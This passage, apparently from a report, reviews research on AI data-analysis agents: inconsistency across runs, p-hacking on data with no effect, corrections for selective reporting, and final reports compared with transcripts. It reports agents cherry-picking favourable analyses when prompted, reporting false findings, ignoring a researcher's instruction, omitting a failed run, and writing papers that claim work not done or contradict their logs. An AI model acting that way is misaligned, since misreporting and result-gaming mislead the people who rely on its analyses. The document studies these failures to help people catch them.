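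Even at a temperature of zero, attempts with identical settings sometimes gave different results. The estimates tended to cluster, which suggests that the scripts followed a few distinct paths. Most of the differences came from how the scripts prepared the data. Some left out files, or handled years or records without a named organisation differently. Others sorted tied records in a different order, which changed which record counted as a person's first appointment. Most attempts still found no clear relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few produced one that could be taken as statistically significant.

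Not all of these differences are errors. The prompts resembled a manager's instructions to a junior analyst and left some details open, such as what to do with a missing name. Scripts can handle missing names differently without being wrong, unless someone has written down a rule for them. The models also wrote their code without seeing any output. A data analysis agent, which sees the output of its code, might have noticed a missing file and corrected the problem.

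*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated supply chain, where the right answer is known. Some producers deliver poor batches of certain goods. No file labels these batches, but customers buy less afterwards and stores change their orders. The agent has to work out which combinations of producer and product are faulty. Its score is the number of combinations it correctly identifies, divided by the number of distinct combinations across its list and the correct list. An agent that finds three of four faulty combinations and adds a wrong one scores 3/5.

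They tested 15 combinations of model and effort setting on four versions of the task, with five runs each. To reward consistency as well as accuracy, they calculated

utility = mean score × exp(−2.25 × CV^0.88),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. An agent that scores 0.8 five times has a CV of zero and a utility of 0.8. An agent that scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 has the same mean, but its CV is 0.5 and its utility only 0.24.

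GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting had the highest mean, 0.87, and the highest utility, 0.70. GPT-5.2 had the second-highest mean, 0.65, but its scores varied so much that its utility was 0.28. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower mean than GPT-5.2, 0.50, but a higher utility, 0.35.

The size of the penalty comes from psychological research on how strongly people react to losses, not from what an unreliable answer costs a business. If only a complete answer is useful, the agent that is fully right four times out of five is better than the one that always scores 0.8, even though the first agent's utility is much lower. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation.

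Newer models still reach different verdicts when they repeat an analysis. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated share returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average. Across 40 datasets with three runs each, pairs of runs on the same dataset reached different verdicts 12 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra. With the small model Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 15 per cent of the datasets that contained a real pattern, compared with the 25 per cent expected from three coin tosses.

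An agent can also be consistently wrong. In the supply chain test, GPT-5.4 mini at its low setting scored zero on nearly every run. The part of the formula that rewards consistency still gave it an average of 0.75, close to the 0.77 for GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, because a set of zeros counts as perfectly consistent. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning on a question with one answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the runs may all make the same error.

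### How a specification curve shows the spread

For a question like the one about free delivery, researchers can run many reasonable analyses and look at the results together. Each full set of analytical choices is called a specification. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and, below them, shows the choices that produced each one.

Suppose the shop's analysis depends on four choices with two options each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 specifications. If the agent compares July to December with the previous six months and keeps all orders and customers, it finds that monthly spending rose by $9 per customer. Changing one choice at a time has these effects:

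- Comparing with the same months last year lowers the estimate by $8, because it removes the usual Christmas rise.
- Dropping very large orders lowers it by $4.
- Including only customers who had ordered before July lowers it by $2.
- Leaving out cancelled orders makes no difference, because customers cancelled about as much before July as after.

If these effects simply add up, the curve looks like this, with an x wherever a specification uses the option on the left:

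```
Change ($ per customer)     -5 -5 -3 -3 -1 -1 +1 +1 +3 +3 +5 +5 +7 +7 +9 +9
Compare with last year       x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
Drop very large orders       x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .
Existing customers only      x  x  .  .  x  x  .  .  x  x  .  .  x  x  .  .
Leave out cancelled orders   x  .  x  .  x  .  x  .  x  .  x  .  x  .  x  .
```

Ten of the 16 estimates are positive and six are negative. The x's for the comparison with last year are all on the left, so that choice lowers the estimate. The x's for cancelled orders alternate evenly, so that choice has no effect. Published curves usually also include a confidence interval around each estimate to show the uncertainty from limited data.

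The variance of the estimates shows how much each choice matters. With two equally common options that differ by D, a choice adds D²/4 to the variance:

8²/4 + 4²/4 + 2²/4 + 0 = 16 + 4 + 1 = 21

The choice of comparison period therefore explains 16/21, or 76 per cent, of the variance, so a manager who specifies the period removes most of the disagreement between runs.

### Agents and human teams on the same data

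Human researchers disagree a good deal when they analyse the same data. In the best-known study, from 2018, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed each of 100 published studies, and 34 per cent of the new analyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance. According to *Same Data, Different Results*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, most of the new analyses still supported the original claim, and experienced researchers often disagreed too.

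Such studies take months or years to organise, but agents can do something similar in about a day. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used the football data, a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and US election surveys on television news and political views. They told every agent which quantity to estimate, so that differences in the results would come from how the agents did the analysis. They used four models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from expressing doubt about the hypothesis to telling the agent to find the strongest possible support for it. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a check by an AI auditor.

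Runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions about the hypothesis. In the television study, valid runs even found effects in opposite directions. The runs differed in how many other variables they adjusted for, which kind of regression they used, how they calculated uncertainty, and whether they combined election years.

The instructions also affected how often runs supported the hypothesis. Depending on the dataset, the share that did was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most insistent instructions than with the sceptical ones. Telling the agent simply that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the most insistent instructions and 23 per cent of those with neutral ones. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it.

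Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18 per cent of its own runs and between 26 and 48 per cent of the other models' runs. It may have been the best analyst of the four, or it may have overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) started with a pilot in which 150 Claude Code agents studied ten years of trading in a large US share fund, using about seven billion rows of data. The agents tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it imitated took an estimated 27 years of work.

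For trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and counting shares explained 95 per cent of the variance between agents. Agents that used dollars found that volume grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent a year. Both results are correct, because the fund's share price rose over the period. Estimates hardly differed among agents that made the same choice. The agents disagreed because the hypothesis did not specify which kind of volume it meant.

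Disagreement on the other hypotheses was harder to trace to a single choice. For one measure of trading costs, no single choice explained more than 14 per cent of the variance. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that in the human study on immigration used in the next comparison, the researchers' recorded choices left 95.2 per cent of the variance unexplained. Settling one definition will therefore not always remove most of the disagreement.

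Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared agents with people directly. In the original study, 73 teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions and unemployment benefits. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues drew 20 of these teams at random and ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same survey data. Most teams and runs tried several specifications:

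| | 20 human teams | 20 Claude Code runs | 20 Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| No significant effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

The percentages give each team or run equal weight. All three groups most often found no significant effect, but Claude Code found a significant positive effect much less often than the other two. Its larger number of estimates overstates how varied its analyses were, since 35 per cent of its specifications had an exact duplicate elsewhere in its runs. Codex's specifications were much more alike than the human teams' were.

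Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex repeatedly test the same hypothesis. With neutral instructions, two runs of Claude Code and three of Codex concluded that the data supported it. The researchers then told the agents to choose the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but 18 of its 20 runs now reported support. For Codex, the number rose only to five. With the neutral instructions, half of Claude Code's conclusions had cited a rule written in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Only two did so with the new instruction.

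Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support hardly affected their estimates or conclusions. But Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that stated beliefs clearly affected agents' estimates from similar survey data. Estimates from agents given opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human researchers with opposing views.

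Differences between the studies could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, and each of their agents tried 100 specifications over ten rounds before reporting one. The two groups were almost the same in the first round and diverged as the agents saw their results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues used a newer model, compared one belief with a neutral prompt, and averaged all the estimates from each run. A stated belief may distort results most when an agent can search for a long time and then choose what to report.

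### Whether reporting the spread is enough

Reporting many specifications is more honest than reporting one. In Miao and colleagues' study, 4,392 specifications passed an AI review, and the middle 95 per cent of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who saw only one result and its interval would have badly underestimated the uncertainty. Producing the set of specifications cost about $100.

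But the spread includes only the analyses the agents tried. In the trading study, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes from one period to the next, as 58 per cent of the human teams had. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. In the immigration study, a quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of the Claude Code runs and one of the Codex runs. Claude Code also tended to put the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving into the same model for its main analysis, which none of the 342 human specifications did.

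More runs of the same model don't fill such gaps. When Gao and Xiao gave the trading task to 35 Codex agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares. The middle half of their estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. A user who ran only Codex would have thought the question nearly settled. Models from the same company can also differ. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of measures, and every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used another. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers, which should help, although models from different providers can still overlook the same option.

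Letting agents read each other's work can narrow the spread of their estimates without making the estimates more accurate. In the trading study, written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, 87 per cent of those using dollar volume switched to share volume, while 68 per cent of those using share volume switched to dollar volume. Estimates converged on some other measures, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation.

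Miao and colleagues use the spread of the agents' results to judge individual results. Their m-value is twice the share of the agents' specifications that gave a result at least as far out in the same direction, so a value below 0.05 marks a result in the outer 5 per cent. Gunsilius and colleagues object that this depends on the set of analyses used for comparison. If the agents never try a reasonable option, a researcher's result may look extreme only because it used that option. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents had not tried. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex, and the two sets agreed on 93 per cent of the results they marked as extreme. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but Balaji and colleagues point out that the example specifications given to the agents varied along seven choices fixed in advance. If Codex received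 the same examples, they would also tend to make the two sets agree.

Another approach is to list the options first and then run every sensible combination. After the pilot, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the options for each of ten published papers and another reject the invalid ones before anyone saw a result. The main finding kept its direction in most of the remaining combinations for nine papers, but it kept both its direction and its statistical significance in more than half of them for only two. Gao and Xiao note that this method still misses any option that no agent proposes. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used a similar approach but analysed each paper only once, so it doesn't show how much its lists would change with different agents.

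A long list can also contain options that don't belong. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, warns against using many specifications to put off hard decisions about what the analysis should measure. In the free-delivery example, ten of 16 estimates were positive, but that doesn't make it 63 per cent likely that free delivery raised spending. Eight of the ten came from comparing the Christmas season with the first half of the year. An analyst who rejects that comparison has eight estimates left, and only two of them are positive.

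## False findings from data that contain no effect

If an agent tries 16 ways of measuring the effect of free delivery and reports only the most striking result, it may report an effect where none exists, even if all its code is correct. Researchers use significance tests to avoid mistaking chance for an effect, but these tests work only if the results don't influence the choice of analysis.

### How a correct test gives a false finding

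Suppose the shop sends a voucher to a random half of its customers, and the voucher doesn't change what anyone buys. The two halves will still differ a little in average spending, because no two groups of customers are identical. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the voucher has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. An agent that decides in advance to compare average spending, and does so correctly, will therefore report a false effect 5 per cent of the time.

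That guarantee covers one test chosen in advance. If the agent runs 20 independent tests, for example on returns, order sizes and various age groups, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

Tests on the same customers usually overlap, which lowers this figure somewhat, but agents often run hundreds of them.

Running fewer tests doesn't help if the agent chooses them after looking at the data. It might print average spending by region, notice that the gap between customers with and without vouchers is widest in the West, and test only that region. With four regions, this gives a false finding up to about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), even though the agent wasn't trying to find a significant result.

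Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?* gives a small demonstration of how convincing such findings can look. Kucharski gave Claude Code random data on 100 invented people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When Kucharski asked whether this was robust after so many comparisons, Claude Code adjusted the p-value for the roughly 25 tests it had run, got 0.475 and withdrew the finding. A new session with the same data reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and suggested reasons for the gap. This finding would still have been significant after adjusting for 25 tests (p = 0.0025). Noise rarely produces a p-value that low, so the session may have run many more tests or used one that didn't suit the data.

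### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often agents report false findings. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary 2,000-person trial of an employment support programme. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, recorded six and 12 months after the programme. The programme had no effect on any of these outcomes. The agents knew how the trial worked and what type of regression to use, but they could choose which outcome, date and group of participants to analyse. The researchers asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The agents also had to explain their choice and discuss its exploratory nature.

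| Model | Main finding significant | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Report included a correction for multiple tests | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 35% |

The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant main finding. All of these findings were false. Testing nine outcomes at two dates would already give a 60 per cent chance of at least one false finding if the tests were independent, and the agents could also divide the participants by age, sex or site.

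The false findings came from the selection, not the code. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6 Luna had written for trials of this kind and ran them on new datasets that contained no effect. The results were significant 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

Real data gave much the same result. The team took data from three published studies, on a workplace health programme, financial information for working mothers, and ethical shopping. They either randomly reassigned the treatment or invented one, so the treatment could have no effect. GPT-6 Luna reported a significant finding on 97 per cent of the 102 resulting datasets.

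### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Three of the four models applied some correction in nearly all their reports of a significant result. But they never returned the corrected p-value for their main finding. At most a quarter of any model's reports gave it in the first paragraph, so a manager who read only that paragraph would usually miss it.

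A correction for multiple tests also depends on counting the tests correctly. In another experiment, agents analysed a survey of 410 fast-food restaurants that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger had used to study New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase. GPT-6.1 Sol found a rise in employment with a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 tests and corrected the p-value to 0.70. When it repeated the task on different parts of the data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests.

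A correction for multiple tests is valid only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported had the data looked different. GPT-6.1 Sol reported 129 distinct analyses across the repeated runs, so the agent's list of 26 was too short for a valid correction. Even so, correcting for those 26 was enough to make the result non-significant, and correcting for 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to the maximum of 1.

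### Replaying the agent to correct the p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different correction, based on how the agent actually chooses. Researchers can restart an agent with no memory of its earlier work, give it slightly different data and see whether it picks the same analysis. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data once, reports a p-value and saves its chosen analysis as a program.
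2. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the data, never using the same person or restaurant twice in one sample, because an agent might react to duplicates.
3. They run the saved program on each sample. This sorts the samples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the original, and unfavourable ones.
4. They replay the agent from the beginning, with the same instructions, on samples of both kinds. After each replay has described its analysis, it compares that description with the original and records whether they match.
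5. They work out how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when the result looks favourable, and multiply the original p-value by that ratio.

Let p be the original p-value, a₁ the share of replays on favourable samples that chose the same analysis, and a₀ the share on unfavourable ones. If there is no effect, a fixed analysis looks this favourable in a proportion p of datasets, so the agent's overall chance of choosing it is p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀. The ratio, called the selection multiplier, and the corrected p-value are

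λ = a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

corrected p = λ × p.

In the restaurant data, GPT-6 Luna found that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with p = 0.0252. It chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable replays (12.6 per cent) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2 per cent). These figures give

λ = 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.0719) = 1.72,

and a corrected p-value of 0.043. That is still below 0.05, but the number of replays leaves some uncertainty. The upper bound was 0.052, so the stricter version of the test no longer counts the finding as significant.

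A reviewing model judged 98.5 per cent of the analyses in these replays methodologically sound. But the agents had several acceptable ways to measure employment, such as counting all staff or leaving out managers, and they picked each one at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't. A reviewer who checks one report at a time can't see this pattern.

The correction doesn't always overturn a finding. In survey data from 46 countries, GPT-6 Luna tested six attitudes to welfare and led with the one that had the clearest negative link to immigration. It wrote in its log that the other tests were a check on breadth and would not affect its choice. Yet it was 2.42 times as likely to pick this analysis when the result looked favourable. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, and the finding remained significant even at the upper bound.

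In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction cut GPT-6 Luna's false findings from 98 to 5.1 per cent. It typically multiplied p-values in these trials by about 19, which would turn 0.01 into 0.19. On the altered data from published studies, false findings fell from 97 to 5.9 per cent.

### What the correction assumes and costs

The method relies on several assumptions:

- The user writes the instructions without looking at the results. If the manager reads a report, dislikes it and asks for another, the correction misses the manager's part in the selection.
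- The agent favours significant results about as strongly on the smaller samples as on the full data.
- The agent picks the same analysis reasonably often. This may fail with a request like "find me something interesting", because every replay may find something else.
- The people, shops or countries in the data are independent of one another, which rules out most time series and maps.
- The agent's code is right, and the agent describes and compares its analyses accurately.

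The last assumption means that the correction does nothing about silent errors, which the replays may all repeat.

Some findings can't be corrected because the replays don't repeat the original analysis often enough. In 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials, none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis again. Gunsilius and colleagues counted these findings as not significant, a cautious choice that helps keep the false-finding rate low.

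The correction also misses some real effects. In simulated trials with a built-in 6.2-point increase in employment, a test chosen in advance detected the increase 79 per cent of the time and the replay test 49 per cent. For a 9.6-point increase, the figures were 99 and 88 per cent. Analysts who already know what they want to measure do better to choose the test in advance.

The method requires many runs of the agent. The team used 240 to 640 replays for each simulated finding, 1,000 for the immigration survey and about 3,000 for the restaurants. Running the saved program takes almost no time by comparison. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to execute it, which is why the method sorts the samples before it replays the agent. Even so, few people would run an agent hundreds of times to check one routine figure.

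### How much depends on the request

The same model can select heavily or not at all, depending on its instructions. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data. When they told it to report one named regression whatever the result, it did so in all 200 replays, and the multiplier was 1. They then told it to report that regression only if the result was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. The multiplier rose to 14, and the correction raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.37. The exact corrected p-value, which the team could calculate because they had set the rule, was 0.35.

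Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded differently to two open requests. On the restaurant data, the researchers asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses the agent could justify. Sonnet declined to choose on that basis in 97 per cent of replays. It picked the same analysis about 90 per cent of the time whether or not the result looked favourable, so its p-value needed no correction. GPT-6.1 Sol never declined, and its multiplier was 1.98. But when asked for a compelling and defensible finding from the simulated trials, Sonnet reported a false effect 74 per cent of the time.

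The wording may not be the only reason for Sonnet's restraint. Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19 per cent of its replays, so it may have been drawing on information about which analysis they used. But disguising the data made little difference, with a multiplier of 1.01.

A model that isn't swayed by an assigned belief can still report false effects. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment by Miao and colleagues in which agents were assigned beliefs about immigration. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 again tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs, but no agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. Yet GPT-6 Luna found false effects in 98 per cent of the simulated trials, in which it had no assigned belief.

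The wording of a request can also make an agent more accurate on some results and less accurate on others. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, in the social science reproduction test, inviting confirmation in the prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible results from 62 to 74 per cent but cut its detection of results that could not be reproduced from 90 to 60 per cent.

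P-hacking means searching through analyses until one is significant. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested agents for it in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment as showing that people will need guardrails to keep them from p-hacking with such tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusals suggest that some models now have such a guardrail, but the model's results on the simulated trials show how easily an ordinary request gets past it.

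For the voucher, the manager could instruct the agent to compare average spending per customer over the following month, for all customers, and report the result whatever it is. If the manager doesn't know what to look for, the agent can explore the records of half the customers, choose one test, and run it on the other half. The p-value from the second half is valid because those customers' records didn't influence the choice of test. But each half contains less data, so the agent is more likely to miss a small effect.

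### Shuffled data as a control

Rewolinski and colleagues test an agent by giving it data known to contain no effect. They shuffle each column separately, which keeps its values but removes any link between columns, apart from chance patterns. If the agent finds an effect in the shuffled data as readily as in the real data, its answer evidently doesn't come from the data.

The test used GPT-5.2-Codex and 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question from published research. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each real dataset 100 times and each shuffled version 100 times. The runs also included changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as irrelevant extra columns or a user who says beforehand that the answer is surely yes.

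The results go through two checks. The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the spread of scores on real and shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of scores are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes this check if the overlap is below 0.2. In simulations where the outcome was pure noise, all 11 datasets failed both checks, as they should.

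These are the results for seven of the real datasets:

| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
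| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary by culture and age? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the schools dataset passed only the Yes check. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore report that a positive conclusion was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets, even though a single run might have reached that conclusion.

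In five of the six datasets that failed the check, the agent leaned towards no, with average scores between 21 and 34. If there is no effect, no is the correct answer for both the real and the shuffled data, and giving it for both produces the high overlap that fails the check. The six failures should therefore not be read as six false findings. Still, every dataset produced at least one yes, so a user who ran the agent only once could have got a misleading yes. For some questions this must have been rare. On a question about contests between groups of monkeys, scores averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 5, so at most about six of the 100 runs can have scored above 50.

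The schools dataset was the only one where the average answer was yes but the result failed the Overlap check. The agent scored far higher on the real data than on the shuffled data, but its scores varied widely from run to run. The result was borderline and would have passed with a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

GPT-5.2-Codex also leaned towards answering no on the shuffled versions of all 11 datasets. This is a much better result than in the simulated trials, where agents reported false findings 54 to 98 per cent of the time. The two experiments used different models, but the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. GPT-5.2-Codex was asked one specific question, was told to consider statistical significance, and could answer no, whereas the agents in the simulated trials had to report a finding.

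When GPT-5.2-Codex did answer yes on shuffled data, it usually made one of two mistakes. Sometimes it misread the p-value. In one run on the shuffled affairs data, its tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, but it scored the answer 80. In other runs it chose the most favourable of several tests. When asked whether age, sex and help from others affect how fast chimpanzees crack nuts, it found a significant result only for sex and answered with a weak yes.

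Neither check can detect a bias in the real data. Suppose the shop's agent always attributes the pre-Christmas rise in spending to free delivery. It would report an effect in the real data every time and no effect in the shuffled data, where the Christmas rise is gone, so it would pass both checks. The replay correction also misses this bias, because an agent that makes the same poor comparison every time has a multiplier of 1.

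The checks also take a lot of computation, at 200 runs per dataset. Rewolinski and colleagues found that five to ten runs were enough to classify eight of the 11 datasets reliably, but the schools dataset needed more than 50 and the mortgage dataset about 100. The check therefore takes the most runs on borderline datasets, where users need it most.

### Whether the agent knows which findings are unstable

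All these runs would be unnecessary if an agent could tell which of its conclusions would hold up. To test whether agents can do this, Rewolinski and colleagues had a second GPT-5.2-Codex agent read each finished analysis, including the code, then estimate how many of 100 repeats with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a higher score. They compared the estimate with the share of the other runs that scored higher.

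The reviewing agent could not run code, so it had to judge from the report and script alone, much as a manager would. Most of its estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the true figure. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true figures was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the analyses in exactly the right order. The estimates were therefore least informative on the shuffled data, where any yes was a false finding.

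## Final reports compared with what was run

The shop's manager will probably read only the agent's final report. The report that put revenue at $53,000 was wrong, but it described the run accurately, because the script had printed that number. Agents also write reports that don't match their own transcripts. At the shop, this could happen in four ways:

| Mismatch | What happened in the run | What the agent writes |
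|---|---|---|
| A number that no output supports | The script printed $13,100 for the South | "The South brought in $14,300" |
| A check that never took place | The agent printed five rows | "I checked both files for repeated records" |
| A failure or bad result left out | The total came out $3,000 above the bank's records | Only the total |
| Too much confidence | The agent compared the Christmas season with the first half of the year | "Free delivery clearly made customers spend more" |

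A reader can find the first three by comparing the report with the transcript, without knowing the right answer. Finding the last also takes some judgement about what the evidence can support.

### Accurate reports of wrong calculations

A match between an agent's report and its transcript doesn't prove much on its own. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Another team had already published an analysis of these records with its code, so reference results were available.

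The agent worked in an ordinary chat, in Claude Code, and in Cowork, a mode that gives it more freedom. In each of these it had to propose research questions, plan and carry out an analysis, or carry out an analysis from a detailed plan. With three repeats of everything, this made 27 runs. The researchers assessed five stages of the work:

| Stage | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 9 | 18 questions, averaging 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
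| Analysis plan | 9 | All nine chose the right kind of statistical model |
| Analysis | 18 | 17 finished, many with errors in the code |
| Reporting the numbers | 17 | The text nearly always matched the logs |
| Interpretation | 17 | 8 fully satisfactory, 7 with a minor issue, 2 with serious errors |

One outcome was the time until a patient could read at least 70 letters on an eye chart. Its reference analysis covered 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs covered only 5,794, mainly because the code used a strict inequality and dropped the cases exactly on the boundary. Repeating the analysis would not have exposed this mistake, because it recurred in separate runs.

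A detailed plan from the researchers corrected the number of eyes in seven of the eight runs that finished. In the plan, the researchers also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but the agent included it anyway. In the reference analysis, every five extra letters at the start raised the rate of reaching the target by 43 per cent, while four of the eight runs estimated an increase of only 22 to 26 per cent.

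One run had a fault much like the one in the shop's join. The agent split the patients' histories into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of the reference's 35,949. This made the faulty model look better than the correct one, with a score of 0.867 instead of 0.749 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients.

The agent copied its results into the text almost without error. It reported 5,794 eyes, although the same model could recall the published figure of 5,978 when asked separately, which is good evidence that the number came from its own output and not from memory. In one exception, the script crashed, and the agent fixed the script and described the second attempt without mentioning the first.

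The interpretations were less reliable, partly because the agent explained wrong results as confidently as right ones. In the run with the extra rows, it wrote that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical. In another run, it concluded that one drug was better on an outcome where the reference analysis found no difference.

This was a small study of one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. The reference analysis broke one of its own statistical assumptions and did not allow for several records coming from the same patient. The agent did not test that assumption in any of the 27 runs, but when the researchers asked for such tests, it carried them out in 17 of 18 other runs.

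### Numbers attached to the wrong result

Agents that wrote whole research papers misreported their work far more often. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields where experiments run on a computer. An author of each original paper proposed the follow-up and set the conditions it had to meet. GPT-6 Astra checked each of the 135 resulting papers against the agents' code and logs four times.

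None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the part of the assessment that covers integrity. These are the most common reasons, as the number of papers out of 15 for each agent:

| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Paper doesn't match the code | Numbers contradict the records | Claims work that wasn't done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
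| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The rule was strict, because an agent failed a paper if it missed any one of about 18 criteria. An agent with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each criterion would still fail about 60 per cent of its papers (1 − 0.95¹⁸). But a looser rule doesn't change the results much. If agents have to meet only 90 per cent of a paper's criteria, GPT-6 Astra passes on 13 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, and the other six agents still on none.

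GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers along with the others, which could have helped it. But Claude Opus 5.5, the second judge that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used, also found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

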